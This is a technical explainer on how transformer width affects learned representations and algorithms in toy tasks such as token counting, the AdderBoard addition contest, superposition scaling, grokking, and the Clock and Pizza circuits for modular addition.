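The other solutions need far more width. If attention averages the sequence, each different token adds its overlap to the count instead of the square of its overlap, and the error can be positive or negative. The largest overlap must therefore stay below 1/17, or about 0.059, which requires a width of at least 29. Relation-based counting with one hidden unit has the same limit but uses one more coordinate for the count, so it needs a width of at least 30. Behrens and colleagues could not find suitable vectors at either width, so these are theoretical minimums.

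Each of these thresholds is wide enough for a particular construction to reach perfect accuracy, provided suitable vectors exist. Softmax also makes perfect accuracy possible in some narrower models.

### Softmax and the trade of width against precision

Softmax can make tokens with similar vectors behave almost as if their vectors did not overlap. Suppose each token's vector is a six-digit code of +1s and −1s, scaled to length 1. There are 64 such codes, enough for 32 tokens. Two codes that differ in one digit have an overlap of 0.67, which is far too much for the method without softmax.

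But if the model multiplies the attention scores by 15, the difference between an exact match (1) and this near match (0.67) becomes 5. Softmax turns that difference into a ratio of e<sup>5</sup>, or about 150, so the near match gets less than 1% of the weight of the exact match. If the special token at the start scores the same as an exact match, its weight is close to 1/(k + 1) for a token that occurs k times, or about 1/2 for one occurrence, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. The feed-forward layer can read the count from that weight.

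The full construction needs a width of log₂(T + 1), rounded up, plus 2. This gives 8 for 32 tokens (again, the published text gives 7) and only 12 for 1,000 tokens. The construction works with one hidden unit if the model has the special token, or with T hidden units if it does not. The most efficient trained models that Behrens and colleagues observed had widths close to this.

Behrens and colleagues also hand-coded a model that uses a special token and counts perfectly at a width of 4. In theory, a width of 4 is enough for any size of alphabet, but the scores have to be more precise as the alphabet grows. Training never found such a solution, and they suggest that the required precision may be the reason.

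Small widths require precise arithmetic. For example, two coordinates are enough to place tokens evenly around a circle, but with 32 tokens, neighbours have an overlap of 0.981. To make an exact match score 5 higher than a neighbour, the model has to multiply the scores by about 260, compared with 15 for the six-digit codes. With 1,000 tokens, the overlap between neighbours rises to 0.99998. Numbers just below 1 in a standard 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart, so the computer rounds this overlap to exactly 1. The model then can't distinguish a token from its neighbour, even though their vectors differ.

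### AdderBoard

The public contest AdderBoard, maintained by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, shows how far the width needed for one task can fall when many people try to reduce model size. Entrants compete to build the smallest transformer that can add two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. The model must use attention and produce the answer one token at a time, and the program that runs it must not do any of the addition.

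The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave the same request to two AI coding tools. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex produced one with 1,644. By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained model on the contest's leaderboard had 62 parameters. The smallest hand-coded model, whose author calculated the parameters instead of training them, had 10. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so these records may have changed. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters that added all 10,010 test pairs correctly, although the April leaderboard still listed an earlier version with 67.

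Entries are ranked by parameter count, but their widths also fell. The model with 6,080 parameters had a width of 16, the width at which a systematic search had found that accuracy improved sharply. Several teams later settled independently on a width of 7. Entrants got width 4 to work by building the weight matrices from smaller ones and training until the models generalised, which can happen suddenly and late in training. The trained model with 62 parameters has a width of 3, and the hand-coded model with 10 has a width of 2. The task was the same throughout, so the early threshold at width 16 came from how those models were designed and trained, not from addition itself.

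A hand-coded model shows that an architecture can do the task, but not that training would find the solution. Zarechnev compared the trained model, which has 57 parameters, with hand-coded models that have 36 to 40, and estimated that training needed about 1.4 times as many. A later hand-coded model has 10 parameters, which raises the ratio to nearly 6. The estimate of how many extra parameters training needs therefore depends on the best hand-coded model known at the time.

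The training data also affected how often small models succeeded. A column produces a carry when its digits add up to 10 or more, and it passes along an incoming carry when they add up to 9. Long chains of carries are hard to learn and rare in random additions. With fewer of these examples in training, about one run in ten learned to add. Zarechnev then greatly increased their share early in training and reduced it on a fixed schedule, and all three runs succeeded. The models had 75 parameters before the change and 74 after, so the change in training probably explains the improvement.

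Too little training can also look like too little width. The 57-parameter model trained for 60,000 steps and learned the task suddenly at around step 44,000. A sweep that checked it at step 40,000 would have recorded a failure.

### What the parameter count leaves out

AdderBoard counts each distinct parameter once, even if the model uses it in several places, and does not count fixed position encodings. Zarechnev's model represents each of the ten digits as a two-dimensional vector, which requires 20 coordinates. It calculates them from three parameters: the radius of a circle, a starting angle and the angle between one digit and the next. The model uses ten other parameters for three different purposes, but they count only once. Ten more values stay fixed throughout training and do not count.

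These savings depend on knowledge that the designer builds into the model. For example, Zarechnev noticed that a larger trained model had placed its digits almost exactly on a circle, and then made the circle part of the design. The parameter count does not include the information in such choices or the benefit of writing the digits in reverse order, which lets the model produce the units first, as in addition by hand.

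The parameter count also doesn't reflect numerical precision. Two of the hand-coded entries, with 33 and 36 parameters, use 64-bit numbers. Both rely on ALiBi, which subtracts more from an attention score the further away a token is. In the 36-parameter entry, this penalty divides the attention weight by 10 for each additional step, so attention can combine digits as if they were the decimal places of one number.

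This probably explains why that entry needs 64 bits. To decide whether a long chain produces a carry, such a model may have to distinguish 0.9999999999 from 1. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so both values become 1. With 64-bit numbers, the gap is about 0.0000000000000001, so the values stay different. The model uses fewer parameters by storing more digits in each number, and AdderBoard does not count the extra digits. In Morris and colleagues' estimates, extra precision has only a small effect, which suggests that trained models may not use it this way.

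### Cases that a random test misses

There are 10<sup>20</sup> ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so nobody can test them all. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 random pairs, its true error rate is probably below 0.03%, but it could still get nearly 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> pairs wrong. Those errors may all be on one kind of problem that random sampling rarely produces.

Long carries are an example. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and start a carry, and 10 sum to 9 and pass a carry on. A carry that passes through at least five columns can start in any of the five rightmost columns, so its probability in a random addition is 5 × 0.45 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.00002. The same calculation gives the following figures for other lengths.

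| Columns that the carry passes through | Expected cases in 10,000 random pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 360 |
| 3 or more | 32 |
| 4 or more | 2.7 |
| 5 or more | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0000045 |

A random test of this size has about an 80% chance of containing no carry through five or more columns. In that case, a model that fails on all such carries but makes no other errors would score 100%. A larger random test helps only up to a point, because even a million pairs would almost certainly not include a carry through nine columns. The 99% pass mark also allows more common failures. A model that gets every carry through three or more columns wrong, but nothing else, would score about 99.7%.

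AdderBoard therefore adds ten edge cases to the random pairs, including the longest possible chains of carries. These cases should have their own score, because failing all ten would lower accuracy on the 10,010 tests by only 0.1 percentage points. A more complete test would include an equal number of carry chains of each length, so that a model could not pass by handling only short chains and the longest one.

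The choice of test can change the saturation width. If narrow models fail only on long carries, a random test will show accuracy levelling off at a smaller width than a test with edge cases. The saturation width therefore depends on the task, encoding, numerical precision, training method and test, and a report should state all of them alongside the width.

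## What further width changes after accuracy is perfect

Training keeps changing a model that already answers every question correctly, because the loss is still above zero. With two possible answers and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>).

| Margin | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 62.2% | 0.474 | 0.378 |
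| 2 | 100% | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 100% | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last column is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, but the gain soon becomes tiny. If gradient descent could raise the margin directly, at a rate equal to the last column, raising it from 2 to 6 would take about 55 times as long as raising it from 0.5 to 2. Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small gradients, reduce this time. Most of the change after perfect accuracy is therefore slow, and how much of it an experimenter sees depends on when training stops.

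### Why width makes a margin cheaper

The last layer computes each logit as the dot product of the hidden vector with a learned vector for that answer. If the hidden vector points exactly along the correct answer's vector, the correct logit is the product of their lengths, s. A rival answer whose vector has the same length as the correct answer's then has a logit of s times the overlap between the two answers' vectors, so the margin is s(1 − overlap).

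With s = 6 and an overlap of 0.3, the margin is 4.2 and the loss is 0.015. With no overlap, the margin is 6 and the loss is 0.0025. The model with overlap can also reach a margin of 6 by raising s to about 8.6, and the loss sets no limit on s. But longer vectors take more training steps to grow, and many experimenters use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A wide model has less overlap, so it can reach the same margin with shorter vectors.

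With only two answers, one dimension is enough, because opposite vectors have an overlap of −1. Overlap becomes a problem when there are many answers, because their vectors cannot all point away from each other. This is why extra width could still help the 32-token counting models when they were already wide enough for perfect accuracy.

### How the loss should fall with width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this effect in a toy model without attention or a next-token task. Each input is a list of up to 10,240 features, of which on average only one is active, with a strength between 0 and 2. The model gives each feature a vector of width d and adds up the vectors of the active features. To recover the input, it takes the dot product of that sum with every feature's vector, adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. The loss is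 the squared error of the recovered list. Widths ranged from 8 to 1,024, so the features always outnumbered the dimensions.

When one feature is active, every other feature gets a false reading proportional to its overlap with the active one, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. If there are far more vectors than dimensions and they spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap is about 1/d, where d is the width. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss.

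This prediction requires strong superposition, in which the model stores nearly all the features and lets them overlap. Liu and colleagues produced strong superposition by replacing weight decay with a rule that pushes each feature's vector towards length 1. With ordinary weight decay, the model stored only the most common features, and the loss depended on how often the others occurred. If the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i<sup>1.2</sup>, for example, the theory predicts that doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%.

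Under strong superposition, the loss was close to 1/d for several frequency distributions. It fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest. Changing the average number of active features changed the size of the loss but not how it depended on width.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that the average squared overlap between the tokens' output vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The loss fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d<sup>0.91</sup>, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of that term. The constant includes the uncertainty in language itself, which no model can remove.

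The larger models in these families also have more layers, so the fit does not isolate width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth also affects the loss by an amount they cannot calculate, and suggest that its contribution may shrink at a similar rate. The agreement is good evidence that overlap matters in language models, but weaker evidence that overlap accounts for the whole exponent.

### What changes in a small exact task

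One condition for the 1/d relation is that features far outnumber dimensions, which is often not the case in toy tasks. The counting models have only 32 tokens, so at widths above 32 they have room to represent every token without overlap. Any overlap that remains at those widths is there because training didn't remove it.

The other condition is that the output vectors have roughly the same length at every width. For cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues argue that the width-dependent part of the loss is proportional to the squared overlaps times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the output vectors get longer. In language, many contexts have several reasonable continuations, and very long vectors would make the predictions too certain, which keeps the length roughly the same across widths. An exact task has one correct answer per question, so only weight decay, numerical precision or the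 end of training stops the vectors from growing. If their length differs between widths, the loss may not follow 1/d even when the squared overlap does.

A flat stretch in a loss curve also doesn't reliably predict what happens at larger widths. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow models, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the others had vectors close to zero, although all features mattered equally. As width grew, more features had vectors of ordinary length, until at a critical width all of them did.

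Below the critical width, the loss fell slowly because most of it came from the missing features. Above it, the loss fell roughly as 1/d. The critical width grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For these settings, the formula gives about 265, up to a constant factor. A sweep that stopped well below that width would show only the nearly flat part of the loss curve and not the steeper fall that follows.

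### Agents trained by reward

The sorting agents that Bhalla and colleagues studied learned their swaps from rewards, so no cross-entropy loss on correct answers increased their margins. Proximal Policy Optimization raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the agent's value estimate predicted. During training, the agent samples swaps from its probabilities, so a small margin leads to occasional wrong swaps. Each wrong swap adds two swaps to the route and reduces the reward by about 0.02. This penalty somewhat encourages the agent to separate correct swaps from wrong ones, but the effect fades as wrong swaps become rare. It also doesn't favor one correct swap over another.

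Many programs for this method add an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over several actions so that the agent keeps exploring. The bonus pushes margins down, and their final size depends on the balance between this and the upward pressure from the rest of training. A larger margin is therefore not a reliable sign of further progress in such an agent.

The value estimate may matter more. The agents computed it from the same vector they used to score the swaps. With the rewards in that study, a perfect agent's expected return is 1.00 from a list one swap from sorted, and about 0.86 from a fully reversed list of six, which needs 15 swaps. Predicting the difference requires estimating the number of inversions, which depends on every pair of numbers, not only adjacent pairs.

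Ordered attention weights could supply the value estimate. If larger numbers receive larger weights and the value vectors carry position, the weighted sum shows whether the large numbers tend to come late in the list. Training could therefore favour a single scale of values even after every swap is correct. An experimenter could test this conjecture by computing the value estimate in a separate network and checking whether the non-inversion share still rises with width.

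A shortage of dimensions explains only part of that rise. An agent for lists of six needs twelve vectors, one for each of the six tokens and six positions, and at width 12 they can all be at right angles to each other. But the non-inversion share kept rising until a width of about 30. For lists of eight, which need sixteen vectors, it levelled off near the same width.

Another possible cause is overlap left from the start of training. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.29 at width 12, 0.18 at width 30 and 0.09 at width 128. If training removes only the overlap that causes mistakes, some of the rest could remain, and wider agents would start with less. However, initial overlap declines gradually with width, so this would not by itself produce a plateau at 30.

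The optimiser can also favour some solutions over others that perform equally well. For example, weight decay favours small weights, and noise in the updates can move a model from one such solution to another. These biases can change a representation without improving any score.

### Convergence towards a wide limit

Theories of very wide networks predict that, under suitable training rules, a network's behaviour and internal features approach a limit as width increases. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this on networks of practical size in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They used μP, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width so that features still change during training in very wide networks.

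As width grew, the loss curves and the logits for individual test examples became nearly identical. Measures of the hidden layers and the attention weights also approached those of the widest network. The width at which the loss curves came close to the limit depended on the task.

| Task | Length of training | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small images) | one pass through the data | 128 |
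| ImageNet (photographs) | four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | one pass | 4,000 |

For the image networks, width means the number of channels in a layer. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training but fell behind later, so the width needed to keep up grew with training length. Training for longer may therefore make the plateau in a width sweep start at a larger width.

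The widest network stood in for the limit, so this test measures consistency, and a representation that has stopped changing with width may still be poor. Vyas and colleagues also found that the loss fell with width at rates that varied between tasks and differed clearly from 1/d. Their fits used networks after only one or two passes through the data, whereas Liu and colleagues used finished language models, so the two sets of exponents measure slightly different things. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume 1/d for a new task.

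Toy tasks usually repeat a small set of examples thousands of times, and repetition weakened the pattern. In networks trained for many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss did not converge as width grew, although performance on new images did. When half of the labels in a smaller set were noisy, averaging the outputs of several narrower networks sometimes worked better than averaging those of wider ones.

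The effect of width also depends on the training rule. In a small comparison, networks with standard settings were less consistent across widths than networks using μP. A width sweep with a fixed learning rate may therefore change how far the features move during training as well as how many dimensions they have available. Repeating the sweep with learning rates adjusted to width would help separate the two effects.

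### Whether seeds agree more at larger widths

Vyas and colleagues found that the variance in outputs between seeds fell in proportion to 1/width. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed this variation, but the average still did worse than one wide network. The narrow networks therefore shared some errors that did not depend on the seed.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when models with similar outputs also have similar representations. By a known theorem, if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final hidden vectors are related by a linear transformation, provided the vectors are varied enough. The paper proves that this conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

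In a two-dimensional version of their construction, a model has vectors for six answers spaced around a circle, and the hidden vectors for each answer cluster near its vector. A second model arranges the same six clusters in a different order. Both models have perfect accuracy. As the answer vectors grow longer, both become almost certain of the correct answers, so their loss approaches zero and their outputs become nearly identical. But answers that are neighbours in one model can be far apart in the other, and for some orders no linear transformation turns one layout into the other.

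Widening a toy model can remove even the guarantee that applies to models with identical outputs, because that guarantee requires more possible answers than dimensions in the final vector. A network that chooses among 113 answers with a final vector of width 128 cannot meet this condition, so the spare dimensions can differ between models without affecting any logit.

Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations on a synthetic task. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, some classifiers performed about equally well but had very dissimilar representations. This suggests that training tends to produce greater agreement at larger widths, but that low loss alone does not guarantee it.

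Language models show a similar tendency in their outputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from five random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Across seeds, the predictions became more alike until about step 256, then less alike until about step 2,000. After that they slowly converged again, faster in the larger models and not at all in the smallest. The loss fell steadily throughout, even while the predictions diverged. The models differ in more than width, and the study did not test whether their representations also became more alike.

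Differences from early training can also persist after networks go through the same later training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different early training and then trained in the same way. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy within 10,000 updates. At that point, a score for the effect of their histories on their representations averaged 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), where zero means no lasting effect. The networks in those pairs still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. The comparison varied training history, not width.

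Agreement across seeds need not rise steadily with width either. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments, networks trained from different seeds learned the same solution at width 32 and at width 80, but split between two solutions at widths in between. The wider networks consistently learned the solution that failed on longer lists.

This last result supports a concern that Kumar and colleagues raise about judging representations by performance. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if separate parts of the network handle the same concept in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues expect such networks to have more trouble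 with rare cases and with learning new tasks.

If the hypothesis holds, extra width could make room for more duplicate parts while margins grow and different seeds give more similar results. The evidence from the picture-drawing networks does not test this, because it compares training methods, not widths.

### Change during training at a fixed width

In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's modular-addition runs, the model's internals changed while its width stayed fixed and its training accuracy stayed perfect. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) traced such a change stage by stage in a one-layer transformer of width 128 that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all of those training pairs correctly, but it got most of the held-out pairs wrong until around epoch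 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

The finished network represented numbers as angles on circles and used five frequencies to add them. Nanda and colleagues used this finding to measure how much the network depended on those frequencies earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove only those frequencies.

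| Epochs | What the ordinary loss shows | What changes inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls and held-out loss stays high | Excluded loss also falls, as the network memorises the training pairs without the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both losses stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the general method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Held-out loss drops suddenly | The weights shrink sharply as the network loses its memorised answers |

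For about 8,000 epochs, the network was therefore replacing one way of answering the training pairs with another, although neither training nor held-out loss changed. Weight decay seems to have driven this replacement, which growing margins do not explain. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, and the sum of the squared weights fell throughout. Weaker weight decay delayed the replacement, and without any regularisation the networks did not generalise.

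The final held-out loss was about 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, too low for the model to have made a single error. If all 112 wrong answers have the same logit, this loss corresponds to a margin of about 20 between the correct answer's logit and theirs. The logits still contained components outside the key frequencies, and removing them lowered the loss by a further 70%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive measures of internal progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures can show when that mechanism formed, but they may miss a different one that the network used and later dropped. Similarly, if an experimenter defines the measure on the widest model, a narrower model with a different good solution will look unfinished.

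General measures do not depend on one mechanism, but they are harder to interpret. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) tracked effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which the hidden vectors spread. In modular addition, the effective dimension of the deepest layer halved after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network did not generalise until about 250,000 to 500,000 steps. Adding a penalty on variance outside a chosen number of directions made the network generalise sooner, at about 7,000 steps.

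That intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the penalty may do more than reduce dimension. Forcing the vectors into eight or fewer directions made generalisation slower and less reliable than allowing 16 to 64, so a smaller effective dimension was not always better. Kazanskii also describes a sharp collapse close to generalisation, which is hard to reconcile with a long gap between the two. The length of the gap may depend on which part of the decline counts as the collapse.

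Sorting transformers can also go through stages like this. An attention-only transformer of width 96 with a single attention head, trained to sort ten numbers, reached 100% accuracy at around step 100. At around step 1,000, its local learning coefficient began to fall while its accuracy stayed the same. This coefficient is an estimate of how complex a solution is, based on how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters. A lower value means a simpler solution.

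In a version with two heads, the coefficient began to fall at about the same step, and the heads started copying different ranges of numbers. Their attention patterns kept becoming more regular long after the coefficient had settled. This specialisation cannot be the only cause of the fall, because the coefficient also fell in the single-head version. Without weight decay, the heads specialised less clearly.

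### Comparing models at the same stage

If models of every width train for the same number of steps, the wider ones may simply be further along in learning. Late in training, under the simple rule used for the margins above, the loss is roughly one divided by the product of the learning speed and the number of steps. A model that learns twice as fast therefore has half the loss at the same step, however long training continues.

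In many standard set-ups, a wider network learns faster at the same learning rate because more parameters contribute to each change in a logit. If speed rises in proportion to width, the loss after the same amount of training falls as 1/width. The overlap account predicts the same curve, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

An experimenter can compare models at matched loss by saving checkpoints throughout training, choosing a loss that every width reaches, and measuring each model when it reaches that loss. If the wide models still have less overlap and shorter vectors, width has changed how they achieve their margins. If the difference disappears, width mainly made training faster.

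Comparing widths at matched loss is not enough by itself. In the modular-addition network, training and held-out loss were nearly the same at epochs 2,000 and 9,000, but the mechanism had changed a great deal. Plotting the internal measure throughout training for each width, with several seeds, would help show whether narrow models follow the same path as wider ones more slowly or take a different path.

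Models also need to be trained until the internal measure stops changing, not just the accuracy, before they are compared. Late progress is so slow that a few hundred steps without change are weak evidence of convergence. A stricter test is to double the length of training and check that the measure changes by less than it varies between seeds. If the models pass this test and the gap between widths remains, longer training is unlikely to remove it.

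For agents trained by reward, the average probability of a wrong swap can replace the loss. The length-6 sorting agents were about equally accurate after 1 million and 10 million steps. If the non-inversion share levelled off at a clearly smaller width after the longer training, at least part of the reported effect of width would be due to wider agents learning faster.

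## Finding out which algorithm a model with perfect accuracy uses

Two models can answer every question correctly and still calculate the answers differently. Modular addition is the best-studied example. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied placed numbers on circles and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some used the same circles in another way. They called the angle method the Clock and the other method the Pizza.

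### Adding 3 and 5 on a clock face

Both algorithms are easiest to follow with 12 numbers, spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5).

The Clock adds the two angles. The network stores coordinates, not angles, so it relies on two identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

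sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3 and 5, the identities give (−0.5, −0.87), the point at 240 degrees, which is the position of 8. The logit for each possible answer is the dot product of this point with the answer's own point, so 8 gets a logit of 1 and its neighbours 7 and 9 get 0.87. The identities multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other. Attention can do this because it computes weights from the inputs and then multiplies other vectors by those weights.

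The Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 3 and 5 is (−0.43, 0.75), which lies at 120 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. All pairs that add up to 8 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, but some fall on the opposite side, such as the midpoint of 9 and 11 at 300 degrees. The algorithm gets its name because each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

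To read the answer, the network has to treat opposite slices alike and double the angle. Absolute values are enough for both, and a feed-forward layer that sets negative numbers to zero can compute them easily. If the midpoint is (x, y), one version calculates

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 3 and 5, (u, v) is (−0.32, −0.61), which lies at about 243 degrees. The nearest number is 8, at 240 degrees. Trained networks use a more complicated formula that gives much the same result.

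Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint is the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A second circle with 60 degrees between neighbours can give the answer in these cases. It puts 1 and 7 at the same point, 60 degrees. The opposite direction is 240 degrees, where 8 sits on the first circle. For 2 and 8, the same steps lead to 300 degrees, the position of 10. Zhong and colleagues found helper circles like this in a trained model, though they contributed little to its final predictions.

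With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. On that model's main circles, consecutive numbers were 17/59, 3/59 and 44/59 of a full turn apart. If two numbers differ by 26, their midpoint on the first circle is only 0.03 radii from the centre. On the other two circles it is 0.53 and 0.34 radii from the centre, so the model can still get the answer from those circles.

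Clocks also benefit from several circles. With 59 numbers on one circle, the correct logit is only 0.006 higher than the next highest. Three equally strong circles with the steps above raise that margin to 1.06, because a wrong answer that is near the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

### Tests that separate the Clock from the Pizza

For a circle with angle θ between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give answer c the following logits.

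Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

Both formulas are highest at the correct answer, so accuracy can't show which one a model uses. The Pizza formula has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the inputs. This distance is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.87 for 3 + 5 and 0 for 1 + 7.

Zhong and colleagues turned this contrast into a score, *distance irrelevance*. They computed the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores 0 because its correct logit depends only on the difference. Clocks typically score above 0.4. Their scores are harder to interpret, because an ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit and the score then measures only noise.

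The other score, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds when each input's vector moves slightly. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so moving either one has the same effect and the score is 1. In a Clock, the effect of moving one vector depends on the position of the other. Differentiating the Clock formula gives a similarity of cos(θ(a − b)), which is 0.5 for inputs 3 and 5 and averages zero over all pairs.

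The strongest evidence comes from a causal intervention called circle isolation. Zhong and colleagues replaced a model's embeddings with versions that kept only one circle, then checked which answers were still correct. The Pizza model's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the midpoint account predicts, while the Clock model's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

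| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Standard attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six principal components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention model's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Because the two formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain 81% of the variation even in a perfect Pizza, so a high score for one formula means little until the other is tested in the same way. An investigator who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good fit to a noisy network.

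The standard model's gradient symmetricity is 33%, well above the zero expected of an ideal Clock, so the model was probably not a pure Clock.

### Width can change the algorithm while accuracy stays at 100%

Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant weights to find out when each algorithm appears. The attention rate sets the mix, from 0 (only constant weights) to 1 (only learned attention). At width 128, models learned the Pizza algorithm at low rates and the Clock algorithm at high rates. When they also varied width between 32 and 512, the attention rate at which Clocks replaced Pizzas rose with width.

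Models trained at a suitable fixed attention rate can therefore learn Clocks when narrow and Pizzas when wide, although all of them answer perfectly. As with Gatmiry and colleagues' two sorting algorithms, a score designed to detect one algorithm would then rise or fall with width, even if the representations became no better or worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this happens because wider linear layers can do more of the computation, while each attention weight remains a single number at any width. They did not test this explanation separately.

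Their map also covers only the networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other one-layer transformers arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

### Are they one algorithm or two?

Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the exact theorem, you can identify a number from its remainders after division by suitable smaller numbers. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 have a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and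 0, 4 and 8 have a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, so 8 is the only number that has both remainders.

A prime such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use, so the network can only approximate this method. Each circle favours a group of answers that lie close together on it, and the correct answer is the one that all the circles favour. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If each circle contributes a logit of up to 1, then by their formula five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give a margin above 0.5 with at least 90% probability. For a modulus of 5,900, nine frequencies are enough to give a margin above 0.9, which is the same margin per circle, with the same probability.

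The researchers tested this description by replacing the inputs to individual neurons with fitted waves. In feed-forward networks with up to four layers, simple waves in a and b preserved perfect test accuracy under many training settings. Transformers needed extra terms in a + b after the first feed-forward layer. In narrow layers, some neurons also responded to a second frequency, but this became less common as the layers got wider. The simple description therefore fits wide networks better, as the proposed sorting circuit fits wide agents better.

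This argument is compatible with different circuits. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza models and examined neurons that respond to the same frequency. In both models, the neurons' inputs varied almost entirely in two dimensions, where they filled a disc, as the midpoints between points on a circle do. An ideal Clock would put them all on the rim.

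In their explanation, each neuron's input is cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ), where φ and ψ are learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons together encode only the midpoint of a and b, which takes two dimensions. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep a and b separate, which takes four dimensions. The researchers estimated the shifts in hundreds of trained networks by finding the pair of inputs that each neuron responds to most strongly. The distance between the distributions for constant and learned attention was 0.02 to 0.03. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from the distribution for a design that keeps the inputs separate from the start.

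Some of the same paper's results support keeping a distinction. Across many networks, the averages of the two older scores differed clearly between the two types of attention, especially for gradient symmetricity, though neither score always separated them. The researchers also found neurons in the learned-attention networks that combined the midpoint pattern with a term in a + b, which the Clock needs. They conclude that attention acts as a weak form of multiplication.

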